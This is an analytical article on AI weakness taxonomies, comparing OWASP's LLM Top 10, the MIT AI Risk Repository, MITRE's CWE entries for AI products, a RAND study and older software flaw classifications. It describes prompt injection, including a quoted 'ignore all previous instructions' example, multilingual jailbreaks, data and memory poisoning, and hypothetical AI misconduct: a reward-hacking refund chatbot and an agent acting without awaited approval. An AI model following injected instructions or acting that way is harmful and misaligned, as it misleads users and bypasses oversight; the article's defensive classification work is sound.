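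Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, a move supported by both the vote and the data. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, which Mend.io attributes to the vote. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP had widened the entry to cover more cases, such as programs that automatically fetch links from a model's answer. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the other risks had become more urgent, not that output handling had become safe. A fall in rank is therefore not evidence that a weakness has become rarer.

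### Why the data contain so few prompt injections

The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would have removed it from the top ten. Misinformation had the widest gap on the list, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. After weighting, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation moved from ninth to seventh.

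OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the number is low because companies spend money on defense, and the danger would return if they stopped.

That may well be true, but the count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if successful injections were rare for some other reason. The explanation also fits poorly with OWASP's other advice. The project leaders tell developers to assume that somebody will fool the model, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, successful injections should be fairly common. OWASP could answer that well-built systems contain the damage, leaving little to report. That would explain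 a shortage of reports in the harm database, but it is less convincing for vulnerability databases, since researchers can report a vulnerability before anyone exploits it.

Labelling could produce the same gap. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and a company's assistant reads it and sends customer records to a stranger. The company may report a data leak, and a classifier may file the case under sensitive information disclosure. If the instruction instead makes the assistant send a hostile command to a database, the company may report an ordinary SQL injection and hardly mention the model. If 100 cases began with a prompt injection and reporters described 80 of them by what happened next, OWASP would count only 20 as prompt injections.

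OWASP's results give this explanation some support. Sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are both consequences, and both rank high by incidents. A false answer is easy to see, but finding out whether it came from a planted document, a bad search or the model alone takes an investigation. A preference for visible outcomes could explain both gaps, whereas the defense effect explains only the gap over prompt injection. Summers has seen the same preference among newcomers to CWE.

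Misinformation has other explanations too. Invicti suggests that many teams still picture chatbots whose wrong answers stayed in the chat window, although models now write code and trigger actions. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. People who vote on security risks also may not regard an unintentional mistake as a security problem.

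The best way to test the labelling explanation is to relabel a random sample of the 6,639 records by hand, with separate fields for the attack, the weakness and the consequence. The labellers would check the original report where a summary lacks detail. If they found prompt injections in many records that the classifiers had put in other categories, labelling would explain much of the gap. They should also check the 1,075 records left unclassified under OWASP, since a report may lack detail because nobody worked out how the attacker got in.

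Testing whether defences explain the low count requires data on attempts. Companies would have to disclose how many injections they detected, how many succeeded and which defences they had in place. If OWASP is right, attackers try often everywhere and succeed much more often at poorly defended companies. Defences can't be the reason for the low count if attacks succeed about as often at well-defended companies.

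Dates could also help separate the explanations. If recorded cases rose suddenly after databases began to use CWE's entry for prompt injection, with no similar rise in attempts, that would suggest reporters had been filing such cases under other names. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case it would be useful to estimate how much each contributes.

### Components and actors

The 2026 edition covers models that serve as components inside an application. OWASP refers developers to a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* once a model becomes an actor that can call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of the agentic list to December 9, 2025.

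The agentic list covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Like the LLM entries, these mix attacks such as memory poisoning, weaknesses such as insecure communication, and consequences such as cascading failures.

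The refund chatbot falls within the scope of both OWASP lists because it is a component of the shop's support system and also calls a tool that moves money. The missing date check falls under excessive agency on the LLM list, and an analyst might classify it as tool misuse on the agentic list. Invicti reports that the LLM list's entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption refer explicitly to the agentic list, and that OWASP regards neither list as complete without the other.

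Mend.io advises companies to ask whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to, rather than organise their inventories by list. A weakness taxonomy could record the answers in separate fields. The missing date check is the same flaw whether or not the chatbot has a memory, and the shop would repair it the same way.

OWASP's approach suits its purpose of raising awareness and helping developers set priorities. OWASP reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition in the first 48 hours. A busy developer can learn ten entries but not all of CWE, and mixing attacks with consequences does that reader no harm. Giving the vote heavy weight is also defensible, because practitioners who have just given agents access to company systems can foresee damage that no database contains yet. For readers who want more precision, Invicti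 says an appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including CWE, and states which version of each OWASP used.

### What the MIT repository means by a cause

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri, Grundy and colleagues (2024) sought to give researchers, companies and governments a common frame of reference. Dozens of groups had published frameworks that divided up AI risks differently. The team searched the literature, consulted experts and selected 43 frameworks, from which they extracted 777 risks as originally presented. By December 2025 the repository contained more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks.

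These totals count descriptions of risks, so the number of distinct risks is smaller. If ten frameworks each describe biased hiring software, the database can have ten entries for it. The repeated entries are useful for comparing how different groups describe a problem, but a large number of them shows only that many people have written about it.

To classify the risks, the team began with existing taxonomies, tried to fit the risks into them and changed the categories where they didn't fit. The result was two taxonomies, and each risk has a place in both. The causal taxonomy has three axes:

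| Axis | What it records | Main shares in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 51%, humans 34% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 37% |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | Before 10%, after 65% |

The remaining risks fall under "other", which covers descriptions that were ambiguous or did not specify an answer.

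None of the axes describes a technical mechanism. Engineers unintentionally introduced the three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, and the bugs affected users after deployment. An analyst could therefore reasonably code all three as human, unintentional and post-deployment, along with most other bugs that engineers accidentally release. Yet repairing the compiler bug would not have fixed the one that misdirected requests.

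Analysts could code the refund case in several ways. One who focuses on the customer's lie would choose human, intentional and post-deployment. One who focuses on the chatbot's decision to pay would choose AI, unintentional and post-deployment. One who focuses on the developer's failure to include a date check would choose human, unintentional and pre-deployment. Each coding fairly describes how the shop lost $400, but another company couldn't learn from any of them to look for a missing check.

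Slattery and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by coding each risk as its original authors described it. This rule is sensible for a literature review, but it means that the shares describe how people write about AI. The 51% for AI doesn't show that AI systems, rather than the people who build and use them, cause half of all failures.

The timing axis can also mislead a designer, because it records when a risk occurs, and the condition behind it may have existed long before. A gap in a robot's training images exists before deployment, but usually harms people afterwards. A weakness taxonomy needs to record when a weakness was introduced, because that shows which team could have prevented it. The 65% share for risks after deployment doesn't show when the weaknesses behind them were introduced.

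The domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The 2024 version divided them into 23 subdomains. A later update added a 24th, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

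Most of the domains describe harms or the circumstances in which they occur. The last domain is the closest to a list of weaknesses, and it includes a subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. Even this subdomain is too broad to determine the repair, because it covers both a vision model that fails in fog, which might need more varied training images, and a chatbot that gets sums wrong, which might need a calculator. Under privacy and security, one subdomain covers both vulnerabilities and attacks.

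The repository provides a common frame for published risks, as intended. Slattery and colleagues compared the 43 original frameworks with the repository's 23 subdomains and found that the average framework mentioned only 34% of them, or about eight. A company that based its risk policy on a single framework could use the comparison to find what it missed.

A designer could check a draft weakness taxonomy in a similar way, by asking which of its weaknesses could lead to the kind of harm in each subdomain. A subdomain with no matching weakness might reveal a missing entry, although some harms, such as the loss of jobs to AI, can occur when systems work exactly as intended. The MIT team's method of collection would be less helpful for finding the weaknesses themselves, because extracting entries from earlier frameworks recovers only what those frameworks include. Incident reports and repair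 records are more likely to describe the faulty part.

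## Deciding what counts as a weakness in an AI system

Unlike the AI lists above, CWE has begun to cover AI products by weakness. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a view released with CWE version 4.20 in April 2026, is a selection of entries for people who build, buy, teach about or study such products. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in CWE. Thirteen are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products, such as missing authorisation checks and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code. Only four are in the group for weaknesses specific to AI.

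Before writing any entries, a designer has to take a view on whether AI systems fail mostly for reasons that software engineers had already named or for new reasons that nobody has named properly yet. If the reasons are mostly familiar, four new entries could be nearly enough.

### The four AI-specific entries

CWE-1039 covers systems that recognise things such as images or sounds. A system has this weakness if it doesn't properly detect or handle an input that someone has altered to make the system recognise the wrong thing, like the X-ray with added noise in Microsoft's 2019 list.

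CWE-1426 applies when a product doesn't check a generative model's output well enough against the intended security, content or privacy policy. Developers can't control that output directly. The shop's refund tool fits this definition because it paid whatever the chatbot submitted. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* gives a real case, a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model sent back, so hostile code could reach a web page. MITRE attributes the weakness to developers who rely on input filters and the model's training, and who overestimate how well these work.

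CWE-1427, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, concerns the way a product builds prompts. Its example is a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The program inserts two numbers typed by the user into a sentence and sends it to a chatbot. If the user adds an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, the chatbot may write the poem because it can't distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's text. A few lines of code can fix this by rejecting any input other than "CWE-" followed by digits.

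CWE-1434 covers bad model settings. One setting, temperature, controls how often a language model chooses less likely pieces of text. MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* gives the example of a coding assistant whose temperature has been raised from the default of 1 to 1.5, which makes it more likely to recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker who guesses the invented names can publish malicious packages under them, and users who run the assistant's code will install them.

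All four definitions concern how a product uses a model or what the product fails to handle. CWE-1039 comes closest to describing a weakness in the model itself, because the recognition mechanism may be a trained model. None of the definitions mentions training data.

The AI-specific group kept its four members in version 5.0, which followed in October 2026, and MITRE added none of that version's 16 new weaknesses to it. MITRE did change CWE-1039's description, CWE-1427's examples and the general group's relationships to other entries. It also added data fields, including one for the stages of AI development.

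### Attack names and old names

One reason the group is small, according to MITRE's note on the view, is that it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. MITRE's AI working group has discussed the problem many times. Researchers have concentrated on attacks and on how AI systems are built. In its notes on CWE-1426, MITRE adds that this is typical of a new technology. The people who find the first vulnerabilities rarely look for root causes, and there may be too few detailed cases to reveal a pattern.

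CWE-1427, MITRE's entry for prompts, shows how hard it is to separate a weakness from an attack. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternate name for the entry but also calls it an "attack-oriented term" for modifying prompts, whether the attack exploits this weakness or another. An analyst who reads "prompt injection" in a report therefore doesn't yet know which entry applies. MITRE warns that a different entry may fit if the developer put sensitive information in the prompt, if the product trusted a third-party source it should not have, or if the case is a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to break its owner's rules.

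One of the two examples in version 4.20 seems to go against that warning. A joke-telling agent has a secret token in its hidden instructions, and a user gets the token by asking about it. The developer shouldn't have put the token there. A badly built prompt is not obviously the problem, because the example code already keeps the developer's instructions and the user's message in separate fields. MITRE's first fix is to tell the model not to reveal the token, but this leaves the token in the instructions. MITRE then adds that developers could keep secrets out of the instructions, which would remove the condition.

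Familiar attack names are still worth keeping because people search for them. In draft data for version 5.0, MITRE (2026) tried a tag that marks an alternate name as attack-focused. With such a tag, someone who looks up "prompt injection" could find CWE-1427 and see that the phrase doesn't name the cause.

An alternate name can also mislead by connecting a new term to an old entry. CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, covers a product that performs an operation with more privileges than it requires. In the AI view it has the alternate name "Excessive Agency", a term that OWASP also applies to excessive autonomy. The names match when an agent has too many permissions, but not when it has too much autonomy. Suppose a personnel agent is meant to record dismissals after a manager has decided on them, and it records one without waiting for the manager. The agent lacks an approval step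 but has only the privileges its job requires, so an analyst who treated the two names as equivalent would look for a permission to remove and find none.

A more basic problem with MITRE's division of the view into two groups is that CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 are in both, although no weakness can meet both descriptions. *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* is for weaknesses that apply only to AI, while *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* is for weaknesses that also appear frequently in products without AI. A badly built language model prompt, for example, belongs only in the first group because it can't occur in a program without a language model.

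This may be a slip, but it persisted in version 5.0 and has a possible explanation. MITRE's summary of the general group also refers to software that "insecurely uses AI/ML components", which describes the three shared entries well. The two groups therefore seem to mix the question of whether a weakness can occur without AI with the question of whether the fault lies in the software around the model. CWE-1427 cannot occur without AI, but its fault does lie in the surrounding software. A designer who wants both answers should record them in separate fields.

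### RAND's study of components

*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, examines where and how vulnerabilities arise in each component of a generative AI system. It covers the training data, tokenization (which splits text into the pieces a model reads), the transformer layers that process those pieces, and the interfaces through which people use the system. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. In CWE's vocabulary these are weaknesses, because each class can occur in many products.

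Three of the problem areas show what the method finds:

- **Training data.** If developers collect text without checking where it came from, they may include material that an attacker planted. The model learns from it, and every product built on the model may inherit the result.
- **Retrieval.** Retrieved documents go into the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, so anyone who can edit them can influence the answers.
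- **Prompt boundaries.** The developer's instructions and the user's text meet in the same prompt, so carefully worded input can change how the model treats its instructions.

Alhajjar and colleagues found that training data carries the greatest overall risk, and that interfaces such as the context window are major points of exposure. By contrast, no definition in CWE's AI-specific group mentions training data.

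Most of the 31 classes, they argue, differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. They arise from statistical learning, the mix of training data and trade-offs in what training rewards, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Many can be only partly patched. Adding the missing date check to the refund tool stops every refund on an old order, but a developer who learns that a model was trained on planted text has no comparable fix. The developer can train a new model, filter the output, restrict what the model may do or watch for misuse, and most of these measures reduce the danger without removing it.

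Alhajjar and colleagues point out that traditional computing systems also have architectural weaknesses that persist from version to version, so partial patchability doesn't cleanly separate AI from other software. The larger difference, in their account, is that AI weaknesses are harder to characterise, detect and repair because they appear in a model's behaviour. They call for clear criteria for classifying such weaknesses and fitting them into the existing catalogues.

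### Does AI need its own weaknesses?

MITRE's references for its AI view include two works whose titles state one side of this dispute: *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a 2023 article by Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and *AI Systems Are Software Systems*, a conference talk by Spring. MITRE supports this side in its own note that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities turn out to result from weaknesses that appear in most kinds of software. The Claude Code bug is a similar case outside security, since the fault was in ordinary code around the model.

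A single catalogue has practical advantages. Developers already have tools and training for the old entries, and a company can count a missing authorisation check in its chatbot together with the same mistake in its website. MITRE moved in this direction in September 2026, when it announced a group that would bring together its separate efforts on software, hardware and AI weaknesses.

The opposing argument, that AI should be treated differently, relies on the kind of evidence RAND collected. If a weakness comes from what a model learned, an entry written for code may not help anyone find or reduce it. Cisco gives a related reason: AI systems generally don't separate the control plane from the data plane, so instructions and data share a channel, as NIST's taxonomy describes.

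MITRE considers that difference less fundamental than AI specialists do. CWE describes most weaknesses as potentially insecure behaviour, whether design, code, configuration or data produced it. MITRE also observes that many prompt injection cases resemble "second-order" SQL injection, where a hostile command reaches the database through another component instead of directly from the attacker. In the AI cases, that component is a model.

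The comparison with database injection works well for some programs and badly for others. The program that explains CWE entries needs only two numbers, so its developer can reject any other input, just as a developer can stop a database from running text that a user supplies. The shop's chatbot has to accept free text, and no filter can cover every sentence that might mislead it. CWE-1427 covers both programs, though only the first can be fully patched. MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective against this weakness, which is too optimistic for the chatbot.

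Counts of vulnerability records don't settle the dispute either. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One is a flaw in GitLab from October 2026 that could have let a user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and trigger unintended commands. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426. Both counts are very small compared with the tens of thousands of records behind MITRE's 2025 ranking.

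But the count depends partly on MITRE's advice. MITRE discourages analysts from using CWE-1426 because it may change the entry and people often misread it. As of version 4.17, MITRE pointed them to older entries instead, and recommended command injection (CWE-77) for most prompt injection cases. If analysts follow this advice, AI failures will appear to come from old weaknesses whatever their real causes. None of the suggested replacements fits when an honest customer misremembers a date and gets a refund, because there is no injected command, no code for the shop to run by mistake and no badly encoded message.

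The two sides also use different material. MITRE's remark is about public vulnerability reports, many of which come from software that uses AI components, so they naturally contain many ordinary software mistakes. Alhajjar and colleagues examined the architecture, which shows where a weakness could arise but not how often it causes a failure. Both can be right if most reported cases have familiar causes but most possible causes are unfamiliar.

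A designer can therefore decide case by case, asking whether the responsible team could learn from an existing entry what to repair. Unverified training data is a good test case. CWE already has "Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity" (CWE-345) and "Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component" (CWE-1357). Neither was in the AI view of version 4.20, but judging by their names, either might cover a developer who trains on data of unknown origin. An AI-specific entry under one of them could specify what to check and when.

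Neither name describes what is wrong with the model afterwards. If the developer starts checking data today, the existing model will still behave as it learned to. This second condition needs a different repair, and RAND's side has the stronger case for giving it a new entry. CWE-1427 is already a compromise of this sort, because MITRE created a new entry but placed it under command injection.

### Four questions for a proposed entry

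The difficulties with CWE's entries and RAND's classes suggest an admission test:

1. Does the name describe a condition that exists before the failure?
2. Can someone change or contain the condition?
3. Against which policy is it a defect?
4. If the behaviour occurs only some of the time, what rate counts?

The first question excludes attacks and outcomes, but it is harder to apply to learned behaviour. Anyone can relabel an outcome as a condition by adding a word such as "susceptibility". For example, saying that jailbreaks work on a model because it is susceptible to jailbreaks explains nothing and does not identify what to repair. A learned tendency should pass only if testers can find it before an incident and describe it more narrowly than the failure it explains.

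"Change or contain" is deliberately weaker than "fix", because requiring a complete repair would exclude many of RAND's classes, including some that a developer can make much less dangerous. The question still excludes facts that nobody can change. For example, customers sometimes lie, and this is true before any refund goes wrong, but the shop can only change how much a lie achieves.

The third question is needed because many properties of AI systems are harmless or useful in themselves. For example, a model may tend to give different answers to the same question. This tendency exists before any failure, and developers can reduce it. It is not a defect in a tool that suggests cat names, but in a tool that decides insurance claims it may violate a policy of treating like cases alike. CWE-1426 and CWE-250 already depend on a standard of this kind, the first on the product's intended policy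 and the second on the privileges an operation requires.

### Four candidates

The test gives different results for four terms that people often propose as AI weaknesses.

| Candidate | What the name describes | Result | A condition that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An attack | Reject | The model refuses a request in English but grants it in another language |
| Hallucination | A failure | Reject | Nothing checks that a recommended package exists |
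| Reward hacking | A learned behaviour, along with its cause | Split | The reward ignores a rule that the system must follow |
| Unverified training data | A condition | Accept, with a narrower definition | Developers keep no record of where the data came from |

"Jailbreak" fails the first question, but the condition in the last column passes. Testers can send the same requests in several languages before release, and trainers can add examples in the languages where the model does badly. The policy requires the model to refuse such requests in any language. Because the model may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next, the entry should also state how often it complies. Another company might have the same jailbreak problem for a different reason, such as the model gradually ceasing to follow its instructions in long conversations. The two cases would then get different labels, which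 is useful because they need different tests.

Hallucination is a failure when someone needs the truth. A tool for writing fiction is supposed to make things up, so whether hallucination counts as a weakness also depends on the system's policy. In its entry on settings, MITRE treats hallucination as an effect of a badly chosen temperature. It recommends lowering the temperature and checking that each software package exists, is not obsolete and comes from a trusted party. The lower temperature makes invented packages rarer, while the check stops the remaining ones from reaching the user. These measures correct two separate conditions, and a taxonomy with a single entry for hallucination would hide the choice between them.

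Reward hacking is harder to classify, and none of CWE's four AI-specific entries covers it. Suppose the shop trains its chatbot with a reward for every conversation a customer rates highly. Customers like refunds, so the chatbot learns to give them to everyone. "Reward hacking" covers both the flawed reward and the habit the chatbot learned from it. The shop can correct the reward quickly, but the habit remains until somebody retrains the chatbot or puts a check on the refund tool. Separate entries for the reward and the habit would make clear that they need different fixes.

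The question about policy limits the entry for flawed rewards to those that ignore a policy the company has set. Without that limit, the entry might apply to every system trained with a reward, because no reward captures everything its designers want. The shop's reward counts as a weakness because it ignores the stated rule that customers must ask within 30 days. If the shop had never decided whether the chatbot should be brief or chatty, a reward that ignored length would not be a weakness. A company with vague policies will therefore appear to have few weaknesses, so the absence of a policy probably deserves its own entry.

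Unverified training data comes closest to qualifying as a weakness as worded, because the condition exists before any failure and developers can act on it. However, RAND's summary refers to "poisoned or unverified" data, and a taxonomy of causes should list these separately. Poisoned data is the result of an attack. Unverified data may be harmless, but it is still a weakness because harmful data could go unnoticed without verification.

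The definition of "unverified" also has to set a standard that developers can meet. Nobody can read all the text used to train a large language model. A company could instead require a recorded source for every dataset, a comparison with the original to detect tampering, or a manual inspection of a sample. A dataset could pass one of these checks and fail another, so the entry should name the missing check. Two people who look at the same dataset can then agree on whether the weakness is present.

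### What rate counts

The missing date check counts as a weakness without a measured failure rate, because the refund tool pays every ineligible request. But many conditions in AI systems cause failures only some of the time. MITRE's definition of CWE-1434 covers settings that cause "an unacceptably high rate" of erroneous or unexpected outputs, but it doesn't specify a threshold.

MITRE had good reason not to set a limit. It notes that nobody can determine the best temperature in advance. A high setting produces more invented packages, while a very low one makes the assistant worse at unusual problems and still leaves a small chance of an invented package. The acceptable rate depends on the product, so the same setting might be a weakness in a coding assistant and harmless in a brainstorming tool. But without a stated limit, two analysts could measure the same rate in the same assistant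 and disagree about whether it has the weakness.

The company that runs the assistant could set a limit, for example that no more than one recommended package in 1,000 may be invented. It then has to know how much testing that limit requires. If the true rate is r and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is:

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the limit is one invented package per 1,000 recommendations, a model failing at exactly that rate has about a 5% chance of inventing none in 3,000 trials. A tester who sees none in 3,000 trials can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below the limit. Ten clean trials would rule out only rates above roughly 26% with the same confidence. A single invented package confirms that the failure can happen, which was never in doubt for a language model, but it is weak evidence about whether the rate is too high.

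A failure rate that is acceptable for accidental mistakes may be far too high when someone is trying to cause the failure, because an attacker can try again. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Failures may also not be independent, which can help the attacker. MITRE notes that a model may invent the same package name regularly, so an attacker who publishes a package under that name may catch many users, even if invented packages are rare overall.

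A rate also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. In Microsoft's memory poisoning test, changing the assistant's instructions doubled the attack's success rate. MITRE advises developers to run each prompt injection test several times, and to repeat the tests whenever they adopt a new model or change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An entry for this kind of weakness should tell analysts to record what they counted, how many times they tried, which version they tested, whether anyone was trying to cause the failure, and the limit they used.

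Outsiders often won't have that information. MITRE found no clear example of CWE-1434 among CVE records. It suggests that reports may describe the damage rather than the weakness, or that researchers who test a product from outside can't see its settings. An outside analyst can still record the failure and its measured rate, and mark the weakness as "unknown" until the company discloses more.

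## Separating causes from effects

The admission test excludes attacks and outcomes from a list of weaknesses, but investigators still have to record them somewhere. For decades, software engineers gave attacks and outcomes their own branches in the same list, and the same bug kept appearing on several branches.

*Seven Pernicious Kingdoms* (Tsipenyuk, Chess and McGraw, 2005) reproduces OWASP's ranking of web application risks from that time, which had separate entries for unvalidated input, buffer overflows and denial of service. Suppose a web server never checks the length of a username, and someone enters one so long that it overruns the buffer (the memory meant to hold it) and crashes the server. The missing check is unvalidated input, the overrun is a buffer overflow and the crash is a denial of service. Three analysts investigating this crash could each choose a different entry and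 all be right. A company that counted by entry might then record one common problem as three rare ones.

The entry for denial of service would also include crashes with unrelated causes, such as a full disk. Tsipenyuk and colleagues similarly criticize academic schemes going back to the 1970s for being inconsistent about whether a category meant a cause or an effect.

### How, when and where

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) asked three separate questions about every flaw instead of sorting flaws into a single tree. The team, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, collected 50 security flaws that others had already described in print and classified each one on all three axes.

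| Axis | Question | The 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | How did the flaw get in? | 32 by accident, 10 through malice, 8 on purpose but without malice |
| Time of introduction | When did it get in? | 38 during development, 3 during maintenance, 9 during operation |
| Location | Where is it? | 35 in operating systems, 11 in support software, 1 in an application, 3 in hardware |

These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of flaw is, because Landwehr and colleagues did not pick the flaws at random. They concentrated on operating systems, which probably accounts for most of the 35.

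One of their examples shows why location and genesis should be separate axes. A programmer could add a few words to a cash machine's code so that it accepts 9999 as the PIN for any card. A thief might do this, but so might an honest programmer who needs to test the machine and forgets to take the words out. In either case, the bank needs the location to find and delete the same words. It needs the genesis to prevent a repeat, since more careful hiring would help against thieves and code review against forgetfulness.

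Separate axes also let an analyst look for patterns across them. When Landwehr and colleagues plotted genesis against time of introduction, some of the largest clusters were flaws in checking input and in keeping users' data separate, which developers had introduced early on. They suggest that such a pattern in a representative sample might be a reason to put more work into input checks at the start of a project. A tree that branched first by location would scatter these flaws across several parts of the operating system and its support software.

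The genesis axis has its own problem, because it combines intent with technical mechanism. It subdivides accidental flaws by technical mistake, such as a missing input check, but malicious ones by type of hostile code, such as a virus. An analyst therefore can't record that a programmer maliciously left out an input check. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* (Weber, Karger and Paradkar, 2005) repeats an earlier critic's objection that a virus isn't a flaw at all, and that the flaw is whatever defect the virus exploited. That seems right for viruses, but it works less well for the cash machine, where somebody has to remove the secret PIN itself. A designer can avoid both difficulties by recording intent and technical mechanism in separate fields.

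### One flaw from four viewpoints

Even with separate axes, two careful analysts can disagree about the mechanism. Matt Bishop and David Bailey showed this in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), with examples including a flaw in xterm, a terminal window program for Unix.

xterm could save a log of the user's session to a file that the user named. Because it ran with the system's highest privileges, it could write to any file at all, so it first checked whether the user had permission to write to that one. Then it opened the file. An attacker could name a harmless file, wait for the check, and swap the file for a link to the system's password file before xterm opened it. xterm would then write to the password file.

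Bishop and Bailey tried to classify this flaw using categories from Protection Analysis, a 1970s project that had recorded more than 100 operating system errors. The category depended on whose viewpoint they took.

| Viewpoint | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| xterm | Improper change | After the check, the name referred to a different file |
| The attacker's program | Improper deletion | It could delete the connection between the name and the original file |
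| The operating system | Improper indivisibility | Checking and opening should have been a single step |
| The system's design | Improper initial protection | The attacker should not have been able to alter that directory |

None of these is a mistake, and they point to repairs by different people. xterm's programmers could change how it opens files, the operating system's developers could provide a single operation that checks and opens a file, and a designer could restrict the directory. Landwehr's scheme has a milder version of this ambiguity. Landwehr and colleagues class most flaws in which something changes between being checked and being used as serialization errors, but allow that some may be validation errors.

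A designer can reduce this kind of disagreement by requiring analysts to name the component first and then describe the mechanism in terms of that component. Two analysts who choose xterm should give similar descriptions. If one chooses xterm and the other chooses the operating system, they have probably found two conditions worth recording, and the record needs a way to link them.

### A deliberately simple list

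Tsipenyuk and colleagues, by contrast, gave up some precision to make a list that programmers would remember. They group specific coding errors into seven "kingdoms", plus an eighth for problems of configuration and environment. They chose seven because psychological research suggests that people can keep track of about seven things. A source code scanner can detect every error on the list, so programmers learn the categories by seeing them attached to their own mistakes. The list leaves out problems that nobody has seen in practice and those that result from high-level design decisions.

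They justify it by arguing that earlier researchers had tried so hard to be complete and exact that the resulting categories were of little use to programmers. The complaint is reasonable, since few programmers want to decide whether a flaw concerns indivisibility.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. In an example from Tsipenyuk and colleagues, a version of Adobe Reader copied data from a PDF into a fixed-size buffer without checking the data's length, so a malicious PDF could run commands on the user's computer. They name this coding error "buffer overflow", after the attack it enables, but put it in a kingdom named after its cause, "input validation and representation". This hardly matters for teaching, because a programmer who gets the label "buffer overflow" from a scanner will know to add a length check.

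Separating causes from effects matters for counting. "Seven Pernicious Kingdoms" sorts OWASP's old entries for unvalidated input and buffer overflows under input validation, but puts denial of service under code quality. A server that crashes on a long username could therefore end up in two kingdoms. CWE includes both approaches. According to CWE's *Documents*, its Development view has similarities with the seven kingdoms, while the stricter Research view was a new approach.

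A short list like this might work well for teaching people who build AI applications. It would be harder to extend to trained models, because a source code scanner can't find behavior that a model learned from its data.

### Chains and composites

The username bug fits three entries because they describe a sequence of causes and effects. CWE can record that sequence directly as a chain, which its *Chains and Composites* defines as two or more weaknesses in which one creates the conditions for the next. It calls the earlier weakness "primary" and the later one "resultant".

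Its main example begins with an integer overflow. A 32-bit program can store whole numbers only up to 4,294,967,295. Suppose it needs memory for 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes each, or 4,294,967,300 bytes in total. The count passes the maximum, restarts from zero, and comes out as 4. The program sets aside four bytes and then writes far beyond them, which is a buffer overflow. This chain is common enough to have its own entry, CWE-680, and two other chains also have entries.

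Chains explain some disagreements between tools. One code scanner may report the integer overflow and another the buffer overflow, in different parts of the program. Both reports are correct under CWE, but if they aren't linked, a developer might count two problems, or enlarge the buffer without fixing the arithmetic.

In a composite, several weaknesses have to be present at the same time, and none needs to cause another. Cross-site request forgery is an example. A customer logs in to a bank's website and then visits a malicious page in the same browser. The page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money, and the bank obeys because the request comes from a logged-in customer. CWE lists four components:

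- The bank doesn't properly check where the request came from.
- The browser acts as an unwitting go-between for the attacker.
- The customer's session stays open too long.
- An outsider can control data that the bank relies on.

MITRE notes that removing any one component of a composite eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. That makes composites useful to a developer who can't fix everything, since the easiest repair may be enough. Composites also need to be kept up to date. MITRE has deprecated its entry for session expiry but still lists it as a component.

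CWE has applied little of this to AI so far. Only one of its four AI-specific entries, CWE-1434 on bad model settings, appears in the list of chains. It leads to a general entry for software that doesn't do what its specification requires.

### From one consequence to the next cause

Bojanova (2024), in *Bugs Framework (BF)*, makes the chain the basis of the whole classification. Bojanova developed the framework at NIST, and every weakness in it has three parts:

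(cause, operation) → consequence

The operation is a small step that a program performs, such as checking a value or reading from memory. The cause is either a bug, meaning a defect in the operation, or a fault, meaning bad data that the operation receives. (Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" much more broadly.) The consequence either becomes the cause of the next weakness or is a final error that an attacker can exploit.

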